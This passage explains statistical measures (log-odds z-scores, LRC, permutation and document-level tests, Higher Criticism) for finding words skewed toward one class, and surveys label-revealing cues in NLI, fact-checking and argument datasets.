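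The raw estimate of a word's probability in class 1 is y₁/n₁, which is zero for a word that has not occurred there. To avoid zeros, the method adds a prior, which expresses what one expects the probabilities to be before looking at the classes. The prior here is a Dirichlet distribution, which has the convenient property of working like extra text. It gives each word an imaginary count α, and the imaginary counts of all words add up to α₀. The estimated probability becomes (y₁ + α)/(n₁ + α₀), and the log-odds ratio becomes

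δ = ln[(y₁ + α)/(n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α)/(n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Its variance is approximately one over each smoothed count, summed:

variance of δ ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

The final score is z = δ / √variance.

An uninformative prior gives every word the same tiny count, such as 0.01. For word A, δ is about 0.41 and the variance is 1/300.01 + 1/200.01, or 0.0083. The standard error is 0.091, so z is about 4.45. For word B, δ is about 5.7, but the variance is 1/3.01 + 1/0.01, or about 100. The standard error is 10, so z is only 0.57.

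| Measure | A (300 and 200) | B (3 and 0) | C (5,100 and 4,900) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of proportions | 0.00100 | 0.00003 | 0.00200 | C |
| Log-odds ratio, 0.01 added | 0.41 | 5.7 | 0.04 | B |
| PMI with class 1 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.02 | B |
| LMI with class 1, in millionths | 273 | 10 | 505 | C |
| z-score, 0.01 added | 4.45 | 0.57 | 2.11 | A |

In the Senate speeches, ranking words by z-score showed how each party framed the debate. The leading Republican words were about the baby or child and the details of the procedure that its opponents called partial-birth abortion. The leading Democratic words were about women and their right to choose. However, Monroe and colleagues still found "the", "of", "be", "not" and "my" too prominent.

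This is expected because the z-score, like a p-value, reflects certainty, so common words tend to rank higher. Monroe and colleagues note that ranking words by the p-value of a chi-square test gives nearly the same order but doesn't show which party uses each word more.

The tiny prior also makes z too low for words that never occur in one class. The zero count contributes 1/0.01, or 100, to the variance, so the standard error is at least 10 however often the word occurs in the other class. A word with 1,000 occurrences in class 1 and none in class 2 gets a z of about 1.15, below word C's, although it is a nearly perfect cue. The variance formula assumes counts much larger than the prior, and a count of zero violates that assumption. This matters more for labelled datasets than for political speeches, because a word confined to one class of a labelled dataset may be just what the analyst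 is looking for. An exact test detects such words easily.

### Adding a background prior

An informative prior gives each word an imaginary count proportional to its frequency in a background text, so "the" gets a large count and "infant" a small one. Adding the same large count to both classes pulls the word's odds in the two classes closer together, so common words need a bigger difference to score highly.

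Suppose the imaginary text has 100,000 tokens, as many as each class. If word C is as common in the background as in the classes, it gets an imaginary count of 5,000, and its z falls from 2.11 to 1.49. Word A might be typical of the topic and rarer elsewhere, so that it gets an imaginary count of 50 and its z falls only from 4.45 to 4.07. If word B gets a count of 1, its log-odds ratio falls from 5.7 to 1.4. Its z rises to 1.24, because the variance no longer contains the huge term for the zero count, but this is still far from convincing. The word that occurs 1,000 times in one class and never in the other now gets a z of 6.9.

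Monroe and colleagues took their prior from Senate speeches on many topics and scaled it to 500 words per party per day, roughly what each party said on an average topic. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, and "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" replaced them. The scale matters because the same prior had almost no effect on topics with far more speech and strong party differences, such as defence after the invasion of Iraq, and overwhelmed the data on topics with very little speech.

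The choice of background also matters. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a comparison of the feedback that language models write for different kinds of student, uses a prior built from the pooled counts of its two collections. This prior stabilizes the estimates for rare words but does little to demote function words. If the pooled counts are used at full size, the z-score of any moderately skewed word falls by a factor of about √3, whether the word is common or not. Word A's z drops to 2.6 and word C's to 1.2, so their order and the ratio between their scores hardly change. The conventional cut-off of 1.96, which *Marked Pedagogies* uses, also becomes much stricter in effect. Demoting function words specifically requires a background drawn from other text, where the words typical of the topic are rarer.

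Monroe and colleagues judged their word lists by whether they made sense to someone familiar with the debate. That is reasonable for a study of political framing, but a classifier can use words that a human reader would find uninformative. Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label in SNLI. A strong background prior could push such words down the list, but it does not always do so. *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describes the method's results on 900,000 restaurant reviews. The words most typical of one-star reviews included "worst" and "rude", but also "not", "we" and "after".

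### Other ways to combine size and certainty

A z-score doesn't directly measure effect size. A reader can't tell from word A's z-score of 4.45 that the word is 1.5 times as frequent in class 1. In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert (2022) proposed a score called LRC that does measure effect size. It uses a confidence interval for the ratio of a word's frequencies in the two classes. LRC is the base-2 logarithm of the end of the interval closer to 1, which is the most cautious estimate of the ratio. If the interval includes 1, LRC is zero.

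With an ordinary 95 percent interval, word A is at least about 1.25 times as frequent in class 1, so its LRC is 0.32. Word C's ratio is barely above 1, and word B scores zero because three occurrences are too few. Evert also applies a Bonferroni correction, which would reduce word A's score to zero too with a vocabulary of 28,000 words, as in SNLI. LRC needs no added counts to handle words that never occur in one class, so it is a better choice than the z-score with a tiny prior when such words matter.

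Of these scores, only LRC has a natural cutoff for the list, at zero. Monroe and colleagues offer a second method for selecting words, which replaces the Dirichlet prior with a Laplace prior. This prior has a sharp peak at "no difference", so most words get an estimate of exactly zero. On abortion, the method left mainly "kill", "babi", "procedur", "child", "mother" and "abort" for Republicans, and "women", "woman", "decis", "famili", "friend" and "right" for Democrats. In speeches congratulating sports teams, where one would expect no party difference, only a handful of words had any weight, and it was very small. The method takes much more computation, and the length of the list still depends on how strong the analyst makes the prior.

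### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what the list is for:

- **How much a word reveals about the class of a text that contains it.** PMI or p(c | w) answers this directly. Both need a minimum count or a significance test as a filter. In the manual page for the LRC software, R Documentation's *Compute best-practice keyness measures (corpora)*, Evert strongly recommends such a filter for pure effect sizes.
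- **How much of the dataset a cue affects.** LMI and the difference of proportions give weight to frequency, which is useful here. It helps to print p(c | w) next to them, so that nearly even words like "to be" are easy to spot.
- **How strongly a word's frequency differs between two classes.** The log-odds ratio with a confidence interval is the clearest thing to report, and LRC is a cautious version for ranking.
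- **A first list of words for a person to read.** The z-score with a background prior works well for differences in topic and framing. An analyst who suspects function words should also look at a list without the background prior.

If two comparable datasets are available, the ranking can require a word to stand out in both. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates each word's z-score on each of two benchmarks and ranks words by the lower score.

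Gries recommends showing frequency and association separately rather than combining them into a single score. In *Not just frequency* (2025), he adds dispersion, which is how evenly a word is spread over the texts. A simple version for finding cues is a table with each word's counts in each class, the number of texts that contain it, and its log-odds ratio.

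## Why the tests flag too many words

Once a word has occurred in a document, it is much more likely to occur there again, because the document is partly about whatever the word refers to. Linguists call this burstiness. The standard tests don't account for it, because they treat a class as a bag of tokens in which every token has the same small chance of being "Spielberg", whatever came before it.

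*Toward more careful corpus statistics* (Gries, 2022) cites a rule of thumb from the subtitle of a paper by Kenneth Church, who used the name Noriega as an example. If the chance of one mention in a document is p, the chance of two is closer to p/2 than to p². A name with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mentioned would therefore appear twice in about one document in 2,000, rather than the one in a million expected if mentions were independent.

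Some words are far burstier than others. "For" and "I" each occur about 870,000 times in the British National Corpus, a collection of almost 100 million words of British English. In *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues measured the gaps between successive occurrences of a word. On their scale, a word scattered at random scores 1 and burstier words score lower. "For" scored 0.93 and "I" only 0.57, presumably because some texts are full of first-person speech and others have none.

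A made-up example shows how burstiness affects a test. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, and both classes have the same number of tokens. The name "Marlowe" occurs 30 times, mostly in one long positive review.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the long essay | 24 | 0 |
| Mentions in other reviews, one each | 2 | 4 |
| All mentions | 26 | 4 |
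| Reviews with at least one mention | 3 | 4 |

The 30 Marlowe tokens come from only seven reviews, four of which are negative. An exact binomial test on the tokens still gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00003 for an association between the name and positive reviews. That p-value is exact only if the tokens are independent, and repeated mentions within a review generally aren't.

The same thing happens in real collections. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compares British fiction by men and women. "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's books and 169 times in the women's, and both the chi-square test and the G-test give a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 of the men's occurrences come from a single text, and 166 of the women's 169 come from two texts.

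### Kilgarriff's objection and Gries's reply

Kilgarriff (2005) argued in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that with enough text a significance test will reject the null hypothesis for almost any word, because two things are almost never completely unrelated. Buying cat food and buying shoe polish have no obvious connection, but either might sell slightly better in cold weather, on Saturday nights or to richer people. A thousand shopping trips would not reveal such a weak link, but a billion probably would, and the significant result would then reflect the amount of data rather than whether the link was interesting.

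To show the effect in language, Kilgarriff randomly split 820 long written texts from the British National Corpus into two halves and calculated each word's contribution to chi-square. If the tokens were independent, this contribution would average 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words, 6.40 for words ranked 161 to 320, and 1.15 even for the rarest group.

A random split leaves no real difference between the halves, so the high values were false alarms. They came from choosing the wrong unit, since Kilgarriff assigned whole texts to the halves while chi-square assumes that each token was assigned separately. The shopping example shows a different problem, weak but real links, which affects any significance test.

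Gries replied in the same journal that linguists should use the tests properly instead of abandoning them. Gries also objected that Kilgarriff had made only one random split, which might have been an unlucky one. Proper use included reporting the size of each difference as well as its significance, which deals with weak but real links. It also included correcting p-values for multiple testing. In a later mailing-list post, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, Gries (2010) wrote that corrected p-values sometimes do exactly what they are supposed to do.

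In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen repeated the random split many times and included a correction. Bestgen started from a study by Oakes and Farrow of English from Australia, the United States, Britain, India and New Zealand. They had used a Bonferroni threshold of about two in a billion for each test and filtered out words concentrated in a few parts of a collection. They added the filter because of words like "thalidomide", which chi-square ranked among the most typical of British English even though all 55 occurrences were in one text.

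Bestgen shuffled the texts among the five collections 10,000 times and ran the whole analysis after each shuffle. Only about ten shuffles should have produced any significant word. All 10,000 did, averaging 170 words each, or 577 without the filter. The method had flagged about 1,050 words in the real collections, so roughly a sixth of those may be due to chance.

Gries's defence therefore fails for tests on tokens. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests, but it can't fix p-values that are already wrong. Making the threshold stricter doesn't work well either. When Bestgen made it so strict that only one shuffle in a thousand gave a false alarm, just 31 words remained significant in the real data, and "center", "color" and "behavior" no longer counted as typical of American English. Words differ in burstiness, so a threshold that is strict enough for names is far too strict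 for words that are spread evenly.

### Treating each text as one observation

The alternative is to calculate a word's relative frequency in each text and compare the two lists of frequencies. Three common tests do this:

- **Welch's t-test** divides the difference between the two average frequencies by its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the word's frequency across them. One text full of "Matilda" makes the standard deviation very large, so the result is not significant.
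- **The Wilcoxon rank-sum test** ranks all the texts by the word's frequency and checks whether one class has mostly high ranks. A text with 408 occurrences of "Matilda" counts only as the top-ranked text.
- **The bootstrap test** draws texts at random from each class, with replacement, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all. It then checks how often the class with the higher frequency comes out lower in these random versions.

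For "Matilda" the three p-values are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.78.

Lijffijt and colleagues compared these tests with chi-square, G and a test based on the gaps between occurrences. They used the first 2,000 words of texts from the fiction section of the British National Corpus. In each of 500 rounds, they randomly put 200 texts in each of two groups, then tested all 3,302 words that occurred at least 50 times. This gave them 500 p-values per word from each test. Since the groups were random, a sound test should give p-values below 0.1 about 10 percent of the time, below 0.5 about half the time, and so on. They counted the words whose p-values clearly departed from this pattern.

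| Test | What it treats as independent | Words with unreliable p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | tokens | 57.6% |
| G | tokens | 65% |
| Gaps between occurrences | gaps | 16.3% |
| Welch's t-test | texts | 4.8% |
| Rank-sum | texts | 3.6% |
| Bootstrap | texts | 3.6% |

The chi-square and G tests failed even for common, evenly spread words, while the three text-level tests failed only for rare or very unevenly spread ones. In a second experiment, Lijffijt and colleagues randomly assigned single words to the groups instead of whole texts, and no test failed for frequent words. The grouping of words into texts therefore explains the false alarms. The researchers recommend any of the three text-level tests.

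The choice of test also affects a researcher's conclusions. Among words that occurred at least 5,000 times in both men's and women's fiction, the bootstrap test found 74 significant differences. Chi-square flagged another 53 that the bootstrap test did not support. These included "back", "down", "out" and "up", which seemed more common in men's fiction. A researcher using only chi-square could easily have built a theory about men and spatial orientation on these words.

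Text-level tests can be unreliable for rare words. When Lijffijt and colleagues tried words with 20 to 50 occurrences, the t-test and the rank-sum test failed for nearly half of them, and the bootstrap test did best. The tests fail partly because a rare word allows only a few different p-values, so their distribution can't closely match the ideal one.

### Koplenig's case against significance tests

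A text-level test still assumes that the texts are a random sample from some population. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, argued that they never are. Nobody can list every conversation, love letter and shopping list in English, which random sampling would require. Compilers decide how much of each kind of text to include. Speech makes up about a tenth of the British National Corpus, for example. Passives occur 12.1 times per 1,000 words in its written part and 4.2 times in its spoken part, so their overall frequency depends heavily on how much speech the compilers include. Koplenig concluded that linguists should give up significance tests, describe the corpus they have, and check their results on other corpora.

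The argument applies to labelled datasets too. Reviews from one website are not a random sample of all reviews, so no p-value can show that a pattern in them holds elsewhere. But an analyst may only want to know whether a word's link with the label in this dataset is more than an accident of which texts got which label. Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, recommends permutation tests for this question because they don't require an imaginary population.

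One of Koplenig's examples compares two short speeches, each divided into five pages. In one case, a word occurs twice on every page of the first speech and once on every page of the second. Randomly reassigning the pages to the two speakers produces a difference this large only about 0.5 percent of the time. In the other case, the word occurs once on four pages of the first speech, six times on the fifth, and once on every page of the second. The difference between the averages is the same, but random reassignment now matches it about half the time, whenever the page with six occurrences is assigned to the first speaker.

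### How to shuffle labels over documents

Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, sets out the procedure for whole documents. For a labelled dataset it works as follows:

1. Calculate a statistic for the word with the real labels. In the Marlowe example, this could be the number of mentions in positive reviews, which is 26.
2. Shuffle the labels among the documents, keeping the number of documents in each class the same. Each document keeps all its words.
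3. Calculate the statistic again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the statistic was at least as high as with the real labels. Add one to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the one-sided p-value.

For Marlowe, a shuffle gives 26 or more positive mentions if the essay and at least two of the other six reviews get positive labels. This happens in about 45 percent of shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.45 instead of 0.00003.

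The procedure works with any statistic, including G and the log ratio of a word's frequencies in the two classes. When documents vary in length, shuffling changes the number of tokens in each class, so relative frequency is better than a raw count. The same shuffles can be used for every word in the vocabulary.

Mildenberger tried the method on 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from two decades. When the decade labels were randomly shuffled, an ordinary G test usually flagged many more words than its threshold allowed, while the permutation test mostly did not. In a small collection of Reuters news stories about company takeovers and crude oil, the p-value for "acquire" rose from 0.0003 with the ordinary G test to 0.0049 with the permutation test. The word still looks like a sign of a takeover story, but the evidence is weaker than the first figure suggests.

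The main drawback of shuffling is the computing time. With N shuffles, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/(N + 1), so an analyst would need about 2.8 million shuffles to meet Gardner and colleagues' Bonferroni threshold for SNLI's 28,000 words. Mildenberger suggests running a few thousand first and continuing only for words whose p-values are small.

Shuffling is valid only if the documents in the two classes would be interchangeable if the word and label were unrelated. The documents should be similar in length and type, and independent of one another. Koplenig compared Jane Austen with Shakespeare by shuffling 250-word pages rather than whole works, and got a p-value of 0.004 for "woman". The p-value was 0.002 with 100-word pieces and 0.045 with 10,000-word pieces. Neighbouring pages share characters and plot, so they are not independent, and shuffling small pieces makes the evidence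 look stronger than it is.

Even in short texts, occurrences of a word may not be independent. A word rarely occurs twice in one SNLI hypothesis, but the average worker wrote dozens of hypotheses for each label. If one worker likes to make statements false by adding "sleeping", dozens of sentences will reflect that habit. The worker is then a better unit of analysis than the sentence. A suitable shuffle would swap the labels for all of one worker's sentences together, so that everything written as a contradiction becomes neutral, for example. This requires a record of who wrote each sentence.

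### Held-out data and third variables

A simple safeguard is to split the documents at random, list the skewed words in the first half, and test only those words in the second. The Marlowe essay can be in only one half, so it cannot skew a word in both. The second test also needs a much milder correction for multiple testing, because the list is short. If documents come in groups, such as several by one author, each group should stay in one half.

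Both halves of a split dataset still share whatever was peculiar about the collection. A separately collected dataset is a stronger check, close to what Koplenig recommends in place of significance tests. An older study had marked almost all common words as typically British or typically American, and Kilgarriff said he would not be surprised if some of the British ones came out as American with new texts.

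A word can pass all these checks and still have no direct link with the label, because a third variable explains both. Suppose a dataset combines reviews from two websites. The first has 800 positive and 200 negative reviews, and 60 percent of each class contain "movie". The second has 200 positive and 800 negative reviews, and only 20 percent of each class contain it, because most reviewers there write "film".

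| | Positive reviews with "movie" | Negative reviews with "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| First website | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Second website | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Both | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

"Movie" is strongly linked to praise in the combined data but not on either website. A document-level test and a test on a held-out half would both flag it. To avoid this, Mildenberger suggests shuffling labels separately within each type of text, such as tweets and newspaper articles, so that each type keeps its mix of labels. Shuffling within each of the two websites would give no evidence of a link. If the third variable is a number, such as a text's length, Koplenig points to methods that first remove its estimated effect with a regression and then shuffle what is left.

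These methods work only for variables that someone has thought of and recorded. In the study of British fiction, "she" and "her" were much more common in books by women. Lijffijt and colleagues noticed that about half of the words in the women's books came from books aimed at female readers, while most of the words in the men's books came from books for a mixed readership. This difference in pronoun use may therefore partly reflect the audience rather than the author's sex.

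### Combining many weak words with Higher Criticism

The methods so far test one word at a time. Two classes can differ slightly in many words, none of which would pass a strict test alone. Kipnis (2022), in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, used a statistic called Higher Criticism to detect such differences by checking whether more words have small p-values than chance would produce.

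Kipnis first calculates an exact binomial p-value for every word, then sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. For the i-th smallest p-value, p(i), the method compares the share of words up to that point, i/N, with the share expected by chance, which is p(i) itself:

score(i) = √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √((i/N) × (1 − i/N))

Higher Criticism is the highest score found, usually among only the smallest 20 to 35 percent of the p-values. The p-value with that score becomes the threshold, and all words with p-values at or below it form the set of discriminating words.

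Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 words. The 5th smallest p-value is 0.001, the 30th is 0.01 and the 120th is 0.1. Their scores are about 1.8, 3.7 and 1.9. If 3.7 is the highest score, the method returns the first 30 words. Chance alone would give about 10 words a p-value below 0.01, so perhaps a third of the 30 are false alarms. A Bonferroni correction at the 1 percent level would require a p-value below 0.00001 and might return none of them.

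Kipnis applied the method to the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 in support of the proposed US constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote 12 of them. Kipnis compared each disputed essay with the known work of both men, and all 12 were closer to Madison's, which agrees with a famous 1963 statistical study. Comparing all of Hamilton's essays with all of Madison's produced 378 discriminating words. In a larger test, with 11,050 literary works by 488 authors and a vocabulary of 3,000 common words, Higher Criticism identified the right author 85 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for G and 72 percent for chi-square.

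The p-values behind these results are calculated as if tokens were independent, so burstiness could distort them. Kipnis acknowledges that tokens are not strictly independent and uses Higher Criticism to measure distance rather than to test significance. For the disputed essays, Kipnis ranked each essay's score among the scores of the candidate author's own essays. Kipnis also found that words with small p-values tended to have steady frequencies across an author's documents, which suggests that they reflect style more than topic. But this analysis left out names and numbers, which are often bursty.

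Someone comparing two classes of labelled texts could calibrate the method by shuffling the labels across documents and recalculating Higher Criticism each time. This would show whether the classes differ in vocabulary overall, but not which of the returned words are false alarms.

### Which errors matter in an audit

A linguist who flags "thalidomide" as typically British on the evidence of one text is mistaken, because the claim is about British English as a whole. But someone auditing a classifier wants to know what a model could have learned from its training data, including patterns that would not recur in a new sample.

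Suppose a spam filter's training data contain 40 near-identical messages from one advertising campaign, all labeled as spam and all containing the word "Zentrova". A careful analyst would count the campaign as a single observation and find no evidence that the word is typical of spam. But the filter trains on all 40 messages, and it may learn to block any message that contains the word.

The number of documents containing a word still matters more than the number of times it appears. The essay with 24 mentions of Marlowe is one training example with one label, so it may influence a model less than 24 separate reviews would. Auditors should therefore list the number of documents and, where possible, the number of authors or sources behind each word, but they should not drop a word just because these numbers are small.

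For a first list of words to check on the trained model, a missed word is worse than a false alarm, so Bestgen's strictest threshold, which removed "color" from the list of American words, would be a poor choice. Claiming that a word is typical of a class beyond the dataset still requires stricter document-level tests.

Words whose skew comes from a third variable need similar care. The website explains why "movie" goes with positive reviews, but a classifier trained on the combined data can still use the word, and will then tend to rate reviews from the first website too favourably. Words whose skew fails to replicate on held-out data also belong on the audit list, because relying on them will not help a model with new texts and may cause errors.

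## Word cues found in labelled datasets and how they arise

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the cues in SNLI jointly predict its labels, which testing words one at a time does not show. They trained fastText, a simple program that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses and their labels without the premises. Whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction depends on the premise, so a classifier without the premise should do little better than one that always picks the most common label. On SNLI's test set, fastText was right 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always picking the most common label.

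On MNLI, a fastText classifier given only the hypothesis scored 53.9 percent on the genres in the training data and 52.3 percent on the other genres, while always predicting the most common label scores about 35 percent. Researchers call this kind of test a hypothesis-only baseline or, more generally, a partial-input baseline.

### Words that give away the label in SNLI and MNLI

To find the words behind these scores, Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in each class by PMI. These were among the highest:

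| Class | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | some, yes, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, first, sad, favorite | because, popular, many, most |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | never, no, nothing |

Most of these words fit simple writing habits. A worker who needs a true statement can replace "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", or change an exact number to "at least two". For a statement that might be true, the worker can add a detail that the caption leaves out, such as someone's height or mood. For a false statement, the worker can deny part of the caption or say that the person is asleep, which rules out almost any activity.

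"Cat" probably became a cue for contradiction because many of the photographs show dogs. A cat on a couch does not strictly contradict a caption about a dog, since both could be in the picture, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) points out that people who work with captions usually treat them as covering everything important in the scene. The same paper found that every SNLI hypothesis containing the word pair "nobody is" was a contradiction.

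Few cues in MNLI are that strong. Ravuru and Srivastava give "never" an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, so with three equally common classes, roughly 59 percent of the pairs with "never" are contradictions. Even in SNLI, the most predictive words are fairly rare, which suggests that the workers had many different habits.

Hypothesis length is also a cue in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, partly because some workers wrote true statements by deleting words from the premise. Every word also occurs in the premise in 8.8 percent of the entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

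### Other inference datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it beat the most common label:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
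| MNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates about properties, such as "was sentient" | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | programs generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | existing sentences with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four datasets, the network gave the most common label every time. One of these, MPE, also uses photograph captions, but its hypotheses are simplified captions that nobody wrote to fit a label. Its word cues are much weaker. Its most frequent cue for contradiction was "sitting", and only 51 percent of that word's occurrences were in contradictions, compared with 88 percent for "sleeping" in SNLI. This suggests that writing hypotheses to fit a label affects word cues more than the subject of the photographs does, although MPE is also far smaller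 than SNLI.

A classifier can score well without seeing the premise for reasons other than word cues. In SPR, the network correctly guessed that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false, as anyone who knows what the words mean could do. In FN+, the cue was bad grammar. Many of the dataset's false hypotheses were created by swapping in a word with a different meaning, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of the hypotheses by hand. Of those the network correctly labelled not entailed, 20 percent were grammatical, compared with 88 percent of those it correctly labelled entailed.

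A dataset can still contain cues when a classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores low on it. Suppose the label were "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis began with the same letter. A classifier could easily learn this rule from whole pairs, but not from either sentence alone. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with such patterns and then looked for similar ones in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues had called an example "hard" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong. When Feng and colleagues added trivial patterns from the premise to such a classifier, it correctly labelled 15 percent of the hard examples.

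Dataset makers still test models without the premise. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large language models scored 21 to 29 percent on this test, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. It takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. If the models were not trained on SEA-NLI, the result is weak evidence, because a classifier needs labelled examples to learn which words go with which label.

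### Negation in FEVER's false claims

Similar cues turned up in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Each example pairs a claim with evidence, and the system must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone, and it was right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for always choosing one label. The leading system that used the evidence scored only about 8 points higher.

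Schuster and colleagues' LMI ranking for refuted claims consisted mostly of negative phrases. In the training data, 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90 percent for "yet to" and 88 percent for "failed to". In a separate part of the dataset, the figures were 90, 96 and 96 percent. They attribute these phrases to annotators making false claims by altering existing ones, since negating a sentence is an easy way to do that.

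BERT might also have identified some false claims using facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its pre-training text. To estimate the effect of such knowledge, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network on the claims twice. It scored 57.3 percent starting from word representations learned from a large text collection, and 54.1 percent starting from random ones. General knowledge therefore added little to that network's score, but it may have helped BERT more.

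*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports similar results for RoBERTa, which scored 61.5 percent on the claims alone and 88.9 percent with the evidence. On two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the classifier did better without the second sentence. That is less of a concern because the second sentence in those datasets isn't evidence for or against the claim, and a partial-input baseline exposes a flaw only if the task needs the missing part.

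### "Not" in an argument task

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system gets a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions linking the reason to the claim. It must pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. One example has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

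Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that the word "not" helped to identify the correct warrant. They describe such a cue with three measures:

- **Applicability** is the number of examples in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other.
- **Productivity** is the proportion of those examples in which the warrant with the cue is correct.
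- **Coverage** is applicability divided by the total number of examples.

With two warrants to choose from, a cue helps if its productivity is above 0.5. "Not" had a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. Someone who picked the warrant with "not" whenever only one had it, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 57 percent of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5).

The cue was stronger in the 1,210 training examples, where productivity was 0.65 and coverage 0.66. It applied to about 800 of them, which gives a z-statistic of about 8.5, far too high for chance. In the test set, productivity was only 0.52, so the rule would be right 52 percent of the time. When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the warrants, it did much better, with a median of 67.5 percent over 20 training runs and 71 percent in the best one. The warrants must therefore contain other cues, and Niven and Kao list "is", "do",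 "are", "will not" and "cannot" among them.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, had drawn the opposite conclusion, saying that nobody can solve it by simply looking at words or phrases. One piece of evidence was that neural networks learned nothing when the researchers added a reversed version of every training example, with the opposite claim and the other warrant as the right answer. But this addition also balances the cues, because every warrant is then correct once and wrong once. If the networks had depended on such cues before, they would be expected to fail.

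### Common words with a slight skew

PMI lists, and lists of words with at least 80 percent of their occurrences in one class, show only strong cues. Gardner and colleagues applied their z-test to SNLI and found many more words that deviated from an even split. These include "for" and "to", which lead the list for the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which have the highest and fifth-highest z-statistics for entailment.

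A made-up example shows why a PMI ranking misses such words. Suppose a common word occurs 20,000 times in SNLI, 40 percent of them in neutral examples, and a rare word occurs 30 times, 80 percent of them in neutral examples. The common word has a PMI of 0.18 and a z-statistic of 20, while the rare word has a PMI of 0.88 and a z-statistic of 5.4. Ranking by PMI puts the common word far down the list, even though the evidence for its skew is much stronger.

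"To" is so common in hypotheses that even a slight skew can affect more of them than a near-perfect cue such as "nobody" does. "To" and "There are" also fit the habits that Gururangan and colleagues describe. Writers can easily make a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose, such as "to help provide for her family", and "There are" is a natural start for a vague summary of a caption.

### Instructions and source texts

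Workers probably pick up some of these habits from the task instructions. In the two-dog example from SNLI's instructions, the true statement was "There are animals outdoors" and the possible one ended with "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest cues for entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues more generally that annotators' biases start with dataset creators' instructions.

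SNLI's cues closely match its example, but this does not prove that the example caused them. The captions are full of animals and outdoor scenes, so workers might have chosen the same words anyway. A second version of the dataset, collected with a different example, would show whether the example was the cause.

The choice of source texts can create cues even when nobody writes new text for the dataset. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) describes benchmarks made from court records in which the text often contains the name of the correct label. An untrained program searched the first 1,500 characters of each document for the names of the possible labels. It returned the longest name it found, or the most common label if it found none. On one Dutch task it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the most common label. On a French task it was right 84 percent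 of the time, compared with 33 percent.

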